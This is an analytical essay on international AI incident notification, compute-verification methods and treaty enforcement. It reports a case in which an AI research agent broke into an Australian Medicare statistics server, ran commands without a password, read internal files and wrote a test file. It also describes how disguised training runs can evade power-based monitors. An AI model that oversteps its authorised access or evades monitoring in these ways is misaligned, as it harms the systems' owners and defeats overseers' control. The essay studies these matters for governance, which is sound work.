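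Several organisations want to connect national systems like these. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, advocates common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and a coordinated response. A shared form would be fairly easy to agree on and would make reports comparable, but it wouldn't give a country harmed by an incident any right to receive them.

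### The US-China channel

The most important cross-border arrangement so far covers only the United States and China. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel later that week.

The United States and China each described their channel for AI incidents in a single sentence. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council published nearly the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due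 "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

Neither sentence limits the channel to serious incidents or to national security, so the agreed wording is broader than Bessent's proposal. It is also far less detailed than the 1986 convention, which sets out what a notice must contain. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, published on the day of the announcement, that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

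ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. An accident with a military AI system might therefore be reported through either channel. Unless the governments agree beforehand which one to use, officials could lose hours deciding.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the wider dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in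 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list those topics.

In Bessent's account, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. This works when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can see what the model does, but it works badly when the weights are public. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer might not know about it, and the Chinese government could then hardly report it. The government might also reasonably deny that the incident involved one of "its" models.

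EconoTimes reported that, as of November 17, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen two days later and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could settle these points, but Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

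### The Medicare case

The Australian incident is a good test of these arrangements because it was real, crossed a border and did little apparent damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal AI agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service of another agency, Services Australia.

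That service offers public statistics to anyone. The agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public interface without a password. It used this to read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and it also obtained a list of files.

The Australian government and OpenAI at first gave somewhat different accounts. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, but OpenAI didn't mention this in its published account, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI had, however, disclosed in its original email to Services Australia that the model created "a small test file on the server". Both agreed there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

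OpenAI took weeks to find the incident and weeks more to report it. By August 12, its security team had reviewed billions of past runs and recorded the breach. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Albanese told the public on September 24.

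The table shows how each scheme would have treated the case. The dates assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, the latest date consistent with the documents.

| Scheme | Was it reportable? | Who would tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | OpenAI would tell the state | August 27, if the law applied |
| EU Code | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI would tell the AI Office | August 17 |
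| US-China channel | No, because Australia isn't part of it | The US government would tell China's | None agreed |
| A treaty modelled on the 1986 convention | Only if the United States judged it significant for Australia | The US government would tell Australia's | "Forthwith" |
| CIGI's protocol | Not as large-scale harm, but possibly as evidence of a dangerous ability | Not specified | None proposed |

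The California result could change if OpenAI had evidence that the agent deceived the company to get around its controls, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that. The EU result depends on whether a breach that exposed no personal data is "serious" and whether the Code covers an internal model that OpenAI had not put on the European market. Both points are uncertain. Even if the Code had required a report, it would have gone to Brussels, and Australia would have learned of the breach only if European officials had told it.

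OpenAI deserves some credit for sending the email, since no law examined here clearly required it to. But the notice was poor because it arrived at least 29 days after the discovery and went to a public inbox, although the company could have contacted Australia's national cyber officials.

An AI agent with an ordinary research task broke into a foreign government's computer on its own initiative. A protocol limited to catastrophes might leave out this case, which would be a mistake, because a more capable agent with a different task could do much more damage in the same way. Nuclear and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, and a safety protocol could provide for similar reports without treating each near miss as a violation.

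### Mistaken alarms, secrets and silence

Until the United States and China settle those points, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche gave this warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a server at China's defence ministry, Chinese analysts would have seen an intrusion from American computers and probably suspected American spies.

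A prompt notice could help, but China might not believe it. A state could also excuse a deliberate operation by claiming that its AI did it by mistake, and a channel for reporting AI accidents would make that excuse easier to use. The best way to address this doubt is to include evidence that the recipient can check. If the notice gave the exact times, the network addresses and the commands that the agent sent, Chinese analysts could compare them with their own records. OpenAI offered Services Australia this kind of evidence. Matching records would show that the sender was being open about what had happened, but they would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

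Such evidence can reveal secrets. The notice might show how capable an unreleased model is, or describe a software flaw that exists on thousands of other computers, some of them in the sender's own country. Governments could split the notice in two, first sending only what the recipient needs to protect itself, then sending further details once the flaw was fixed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, but warns that distrust between the governments could hinder even that.

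Companies and governments may also fear that others will treat a notice as an admission of fault. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure brought public criticism from Albanese. The disclosure also strengthened the case for AI legislation in Australia. Similarly, when South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments banned travel from southern Africa within days. South African officials complained that their country was being punished for its openness.

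A no-fault rule would reduce this problem. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI protocol could similarly provide that a timely notice is not an admission of liability and that other parties can't use it as proof of a breach. They could still act on evidence they found independently, so that reporting a breach wouldn't by itself excuse it.

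Clear triggers would make it harder to justify silence by claiming that an incident wasn't serious enough to report. The International Health Regulations, which govern how states report outbreaks, offer a better model than the 1986 convention. For most diseases, officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment.

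An AI version might ask these questions:

- Did the model do something its operator had not authorised?
- Did it affect computers or people in another country?
- Could it happen again on a larger scale?
- Could the other government mistake it for an attack?

Based on the published facts, the Medicare case would meet at least the first two tests, so the United States would have had to notify Australia. But developers run AI agents billions of times, and if even a tiny share of those runs caused minor intrusions, governments could receive so many notices that they miss the important ones. Governments could collect the minor cases in a monthly summary and keep the urgent channel for incidents that meet three or four of the tests.

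The channel also needs people at both ends who understand the message. The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement, staffed around the clock and using standard message formats. The centers have handled missile launch notices since then. For AI, the natural contacts would be national cyber-emergency teams, with experts from the AI safety institutes on call. A named contact in Canberra would have eliminated most of the 36 hours that OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread, and perhaps most of the nine days before senior officials heard about it.

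Even a well-staffed hotline is useless if one side won't answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister. Regular practice might make refusal less likely, because officials would be used to answering and a sudden silence would itself be a signal. The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline test it every hour. The IAEA's simplest exercises only check whether each country's contact point responds, while its largest, held every few years, simulate a severe accident. The United States and China could start with a weekly test message and later rehearse an imaginary incident, which would also require them to decide who does what after an alert.

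None of these measures helps if the developer doesn't know what its model has done. In both California and the EU, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so a company that rarely checks its records can report an incident months after it happened without breaking the rule. A protocol could reduce this delay by requiring developers to review the records of any agent with internet access within a set time, such as a week. In the Medicare case, a review within a week would have found the breach by June 26. Under the EU's five-day deadline, the report would then have been due on July 1, 71 days before OpenAI sent its email.

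## How compliance could be checked

A government that receives a report about a rival's AI has to decide whether to believe it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientists who advise the Secretary-General, notes that companies' own reports do not replace checks by outsiders. CIGI's protocol would forbid states to allow AI that poses an "unacceptable" risk, but inspectors could not tell from that rule alone what to look for in a data center.

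### From a promise to a claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how goals like this can become "concrete, checkable claims". Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper, which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published in November.

A checkable claim specifies the chips, the period and the limit. For example, a claim could state that no training run on the 100,000 chips at a certain site exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP between January 1 and March 31. Inspectors can count the chips, and evidence of a single larger run would disprove the claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three other examples: that certain chips only run existing models, that the model on them is one that passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

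The claim about the 100,000 chips covers much less than CIGI's promise because it concerns only the compute at one site. Other governments would also need to know that the country has no large undeclared site and that its companies' models have passed their tests. The first is especially hard to establish because inspectors would have to show that something doesn't exist.

The choice of rule also affects how hard compliance is to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips are used only for inference (running a finished model) from checking that training stays within a limit. Checking a training limit is arguably harder technically, but it lets some training continue. Lui sees growing interest in starting with inference-only checks and warns against relying on them entirely. All three draft agreements would allow some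 training, so they would also need checks on training limits.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking compliance and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Broadly, the oversight-based approach relies on people who inspect sites and ask questions, the proof-based approach uses mathematical evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, and the infrastructure-based approach uses equipment in the chips and data centers. Most methods that other researchers have proposed or tested fit one of these descriptions, though some combine two.

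### Inspectors, chip registers and witnesses

Oversight would start with a register of chips. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report where they installed it and any later move. Inspectors would then visit data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they could count the chips, compare their identifiers with the register and look for signs of tampering.

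*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its declared design to check for hidden rooms of computers. Cameras could show whether anyone moved chips or interfered with monitoring equipment between visits.

A register is practical for new chips because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find them by combining sales records, electricity use, tip-offs and short-notice inspections.

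Evidence from China suggests that a register could easily miss chips. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but in November 2026 Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported signs of them in six models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies. Will DePue, who wrote the report, recovered traces of the models' starting values from their published weights and looked for hardware settings that would reproduce them. DePue confirmed the match for two models on actual Blackwell chips.

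This is evidence, but not proof, that the companies trained the models on Blackwell chips, and it can't show which country the chips were in. The method's main advantage for verification is that nobody had to let DePue into a data center, but it works only if a company publishes its weights.

An inspection can confirm that the chips are at their registered locations but not what they are computing, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or answering questions. Inspectors also learn a good deal about the site's layout, security and suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect unrelated secrets during a surprise inspection by covering equipment and logging off computers, but at a data center the computers are what inspectors need to check.

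Employees may know what the chips are doing. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms, and the RAND paper notes that whistleblower programs could still work if a developer split its training among many small sites. They would be much less effective in a country where revealing a state project could lead to a long prison sentence.

None of this requires new technology. The main obstacle is getting permission, especially for the continuous physical access that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have at first.

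### Proofs and repeated calculations

Proof-based methods provide evidence of what the chips computed while keeping the model secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. The developer first commits to a model with a short code derived from its weights, which nobody could match with different weights. For each answer, the developer can then produce a cryptographic proof that the answer came from that model. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights.

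If a safety institute tested a model and approved its release, proofs could later confirm that the company was still running that model for customers and hadn't replaced it with a more dangerous version. Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help to check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

A proof covers only the calculation that someone chose to prove. A company could prove the calculation behind every answer from its public model while training a forbidden model on other chips.

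Speed has been the main technical obstacle, because producing a proof used to take many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which describes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that the gap has been closing for two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. A treaty with a compute threshold would need proofs of how much compute a training run used, and these are at an earlier stage.

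Another method is to repeat some of the calculations. A device on the data center's network connection records a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters and leaves, and the operator keeps the original data. Inspectors later pick some records at random, and a separate, secure group of computers runs the declared model on the same inputs. The outputs should match the original ones. One difficulty is that chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype at the May workshop that overcomes this problem, and Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips.

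*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recording device for such a scheme. The device passes on only hashes, so it doesn't reveal customers' conversations. It monitors only the link between the data center and the outside world, so it doesn't directly prevent secret work, though it makes the results harder to get out of the building. Somebody would also have to check the building for hidden transmitters. The computers that repeat the calculations need a copy of the model's weights, and both governments would have to trust whoever ran them.

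Proofs of compliance have some academic support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and points out that cryptography can prove such facts without revealing weights or data. Dong writes as a scholar, so the article isn't evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

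### Chips, power meters and satellites

Some recent AI chips can issue a signed statement about the software they are running, a feature of confidential computing. An outsider can use the statement to confirm that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has altered the code. However, the outsider must trust the chip's designer, and the feature offers only limited protection against someone who attacks the chip physically. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions generally can't handle the largest models, and concludes that signed statements from chips inside a rival state's data center are probably not enough by themselves. China would have particular reason to doubt statements from chips designed by an American company.

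Measuring electricity from outside the chips avoids some of this dependence. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and update the model, then repeat, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference generally lacks this rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter could detect this rhythm even when an operator had mixed training with declared inference. The method detected most disguised runs within a day. Runs using the best disguise the researchers found went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but they needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. On the same chips, a 30-day run would take 58 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it by other means.

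Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by a single H200 chip for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a monitor only on readings from permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

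Those are impressive results for an early test, but the model had only 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. Kimpson also didn't test the monitor against an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat it. Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies in which software trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden work classified 97 and 98 percent of cases correctly, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against some unfamiliar disguises.

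Kimpson's monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out one type of permitted work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But when the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor on known training exposed only some of these failures, so inspectors would have to control what the chips did during the recording.

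False alarms would also multiply at a large site. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips. This makes sense because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

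A simpler measurement is the site's total electricity use. Inspectors would calculate how much power the declared chips should need and compare it with the actual figure. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts. A second group of chips of that size would be obvious, but 1,000 undeclared chips would add only 1 percent, which could easily go unnoticed within normal variation.

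Satellites can help find large data centers, because new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible from above. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of such sites. Most of the sites it follows are publicly known, so its work doesn't show how well satellites would find one that a government was trying to hide. Satellite images also can't show what the chips inside are computing.

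### Checking a sample

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, since they couldn't examine every chip in a large country. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and misuses 1 percent of them. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being properly used, so the chance that all 300 chips in a sample are properly used is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Inspectors who checked 300 chips would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip.

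The table shows how this changes if the country misuses fewer chips. The last column assumes the chips are H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Misused chips out of 100,000 | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Chance of finding one in 3,000 checks | Time the misused chips need for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | About 290 days |
| 100 | 26% | 95% | About 8 years |
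| 10 | 3% | 26% | About 80 years |

Inspectors would usually miss violations involving very few chips, but those chips would take too long to train a frontier model. They could still be used to do other harm, for example by training an existing model further. A hundred chips could reach the limit MIRI's draft sets on such training, 10²³ FLOP, in about 29 days.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the chips, that the operator can't hide misuse once it learns which ones they have chosen, and that checks never miss misuse. Protected records of past work would make the second assumption more realistic, because the operator couldn't change them when inspectors arrived.

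Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling declared ones. If the country had another 20,000 chips in a secret building, inspectors could check all 100,000 declared chips and find nothing wrong.

Tests can also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of properly used chips, 1,000 checks in an honest country will produce about ten false alarms. Even 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one, the same as the chance of finding a real violation in the first example. A single alarm would therefore be almost no evidence of cheating.

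Inspectors could run a second test on every chip that failed the first. If the second test also had a 1 percent error rate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, the average number of wrong accusations would fall from ten to 0.1. But an unusual, legal program might cause a chip to fail both tests. A protocol should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and allow penalties only after inspectors confirm a violation.

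### The ban on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but the convention gave nobody the right to visit it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

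The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to strengthen it. Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, although many states don't submit them. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol on inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence programmes. Opponents of AI inspections could make the same two arguments.

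The convention still has some value, because governments now treat biological weapons as illegitimate and no state openly admits to having them. The ban was unusually easy for the United States to accept without verification. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, partly because officials thought the weapons had little military value, so the United States would lose little if others cheated. Governments see much more value in frontier AI. A state that gave it up could fall behind a rival that secretly continued, so it would want much better evidence that the rival had stopped.

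### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks on nuclear material, are much stronger. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and open it to inspection. They also give the IAEA the designs of their nuclear plants. Inspectors check the designs, measure the material, take samples, install seals and cameras, and compare the results with the state's accounts. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, and the agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

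Checking a sample of declared chips would miss undeclared ones, and the IAEA's safeguards once had the same gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it report more of their activities, and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. Tiny particles of uranium on a wall can reveal undeclared work.

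Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent for continuous checks at data centers. The comparison works for the chips themselves, which inspectors can count and seal in storage. It works less well for monitoring how chips are used, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within seconds without leaving a physical trace like uranium dust.

The IAEA is also a poor guide to how the United States and China would inspect each other, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. In 1974 they signed a treaty to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured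 an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the governments agreed on new verification rules. Amodo mentions this experiment as an inspiration for work on AI.

### Whether the checks would be good enough

Researchers disagree more about how much the current limits of verification tools matter than about what those limits are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from a team led by the University of Oxford, is fairly optimistic, finding that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. The RAND working paper describes six largely independent layers of verification but warns that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

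Several layers of verification could be effective together even if each was weak. If six independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in 64. But layers that depend on knowing where the chips are would all fail at a hidden site.

Secrecy limits every approach, because evidence that reassures a rival can also help it steal a model or attack a data center. The Oxford report describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Power meters reveal relatively little, which could make them more acceptable than other methods. Researchers at the May workshop also suggested publishing sensor designs so that both sides could confirm the sensors didn't transmit anything extra. Operators of military data centers might still refuse any device that a rival had helped design.

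Hidden sites are a more fundamental problem. A group of 1,000 H100 chips uses about as much electricity as 1,200 American homes and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take it about 290 days, during which an employee might reveal the site or an intelligence agency might trace the chips. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 32 days two years later. As training takes less compute, small sites become more dangerous and inspectors have less time to find them.

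The tools for verifying AI workloads may also take too long to build. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they aren't ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centers to reopen. The shutdown would be very expensive, since the same data centers run the models that more than a billion people use.

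Some of the necessary testing has begun. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification devices for a government-funded team to attack. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Demand for such work has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures.

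Wagman (2026), who once led Israel's authority against money laundering, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible and unnecessary. Wagman thinks an agreement can work if the chance of detection and the consequences of cheating are great enough to deter governments.

The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what a government could gain from it. If a government would gain 10 points by getting away with a violation and lose 30 by being caught, it should expect to lose by cheating when the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent. But if a secret project could produce a decisive advantage worth 1,000 points, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97 percent for the same penalty to deter it.

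Wagman's argument is therefore convincing for modest duties. If a protocol only required states to declare large data centers and give notice of large training runs, a government would gain little from breaking it, and inspections, electricity records and satellites would have a fair chance of catching it. Governments could adopt those duties with existing methods. The argument is less convincing for MIRI's ban, which assumes that a single secret project could be catastrophic. No combination of methods has yet come close to 97 percent detection against a government trying to hide one.

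The United States and China could begin with something like the 1988 experiment. Each could let the other's engineers count the chips at one of its civilian data centers and install a power meter that both countries had examined. The host could then run training and inference at times known only to it, and the two countries could see how often the visitors told them apart.

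## What would happen when a state breaks the rules or stays out

Once inspectors confirm that a company has trained a forbidden model, somebody has to stop the company from using it or training another. A treaty body could rarely do that itself, because the company's chips, staff and bank accounts are in a country with its own police and courts. A protocol would therefore need each government to enforce the rules against its own developers, and other governments to respond if it failed to.

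### Enforcement at home

A government can require a licence for large training runs, audit licensed developers, fine them for violations and order them to stop. It can also put officials inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants.

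Governments differ in how much of this they can already do. China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), including mandatory registration and testing of models. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw the model from the EU market. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties under its law begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a developer of that size takes in $1 million in less than a day. The United States has no federal licensing law for frontier models, so Congress would probably have to pass one before the country could carry out a strict protocol.

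Under MIRI's draft, each state would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, run a secure channel for researchers who discovered a restricted method by accident, and penalise anyone who did forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may have to be severe, and point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and prison.

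Pressure from other states works only if the government can control the company. Suppose a British company trains an illegal model and other parties threaten Britain with sanctions. If no British official has the power to stop the training, the government can't comply quickly. A court might also suspend an order to stop while the company appeals. Britain would still be in breach, because under the Vienna Convention a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

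If the British government finds the illegal run first and stops it, other states may have nothing to punish. CIGI's protocol would forbid a state to "allow" dangerous AI, and a government that promptly shut down a secret run could reasonably say it had not allowed it. MIRI's draft is stricter about forbidden research, which each state must prevent as well as prohibit, so a government might hesitate to report a violation it had just discovered. Drafters could avoid this by counting a state as compliant if it promptly finds, corrects and reports a violation.

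### From suspicion to sanctions

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides an example of states taking action against another state, from investigation to penalty. In April 2020, investigators from the convention's international organisation concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017. In July the organisation's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, produced and stored those weapons. Syria didn't do so, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the member states imposed a mild penalty by suspending its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Russia, Syria's ally, had no veto in the organisation, although it had used its veto in the UN Security Council in 2017 to end a separate investigation.

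CIGI's and MIRI's proposals contain most of the same steps, but different bodies would take them.

| Step | CIGI's protocol | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The agency monitors governments and firms | Any party can question another, and the Executive Council can order an inspection |
| Finding | The adjudicator reports to the council | The Executive Council decides |
| Time to correct | No period given | No period given |
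| Loss of benefits | The council decides, with advice from the agency and adjudicator | The Executive Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware |
| Sanctions | The council decides | The Executive Council can call for them, and states can also act on their own |

For the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues concentrate on an earlier stage, the pause that each state would enforce at home.

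MIRI's draft has the tightest deadlines. A state that received a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council then called for an inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

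Even five days may be too long. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10²⁵ in three days, so a run could finish before the government had to explain it. Scher and colleagues accept that the deadline may need to be shorter, but requiring the state to pause the run while it prepared its answer would help more. A pause of a few days would cost an innocent developer some money, and the protocol could provide for compensation if the complaint proved unfounded.

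A period for correction also matters because some breaches will be mistakes, such as a developer miscounting its training compute. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, uses a public "grey list" as an intermediate step. As *Do Warnings Change Behavior* explains, the list names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their systems, and the FATF monitors them more closely while they do. It keeps a separate list of high-risk countries and calls on its members to take action against them. An AI protocol could similarly give a state 30 days to secure a model's weights, hand over the training records and discipline the company before the state lost any benefits. Studies differ on how much being on the grey list harms a country financially, but many governments work hard to get off it.

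### When the accused can block the decision

These procedures would work best against countries of modest power. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft would act by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let the United States or China veto a finding against itself, as well as the inspection that might lead to one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. An AI protocol should copy that rule, or at least exclude the accused state from the vote. Appealing to the UN Security Council wouldn't solve the problem, because both countries have a veto there too.

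The World Trade Organization shows how a powerful state can get around even a strong procedure. Its members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and from December 2019 the appeals body could no longer take new cases. A government that lost could then prevent the ruling from being adopted by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

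If the Executive Council can't act, MIRI's draft still allows individual states to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions and visa bans should normally come first. As a last resort, states could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data center. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that being explicit about these actions strengthens deterrence, and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

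The provision for military strikes is the weakest part of the draft. The United States or China could veto the council's review of its own attack. Parties would have to agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but non-parties would not be bound by that agreement. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack that has already occurred, and many governments reject a broad right to strike first. Between two nuclear powers, an attack on a data center could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

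Economic pressure is safer, but its strength depends on who makes the chips. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Losing access to those chips would be a severe penalty for Britain, India or the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to act against the country they rely on for their defence to impose the same penalty on the United States.

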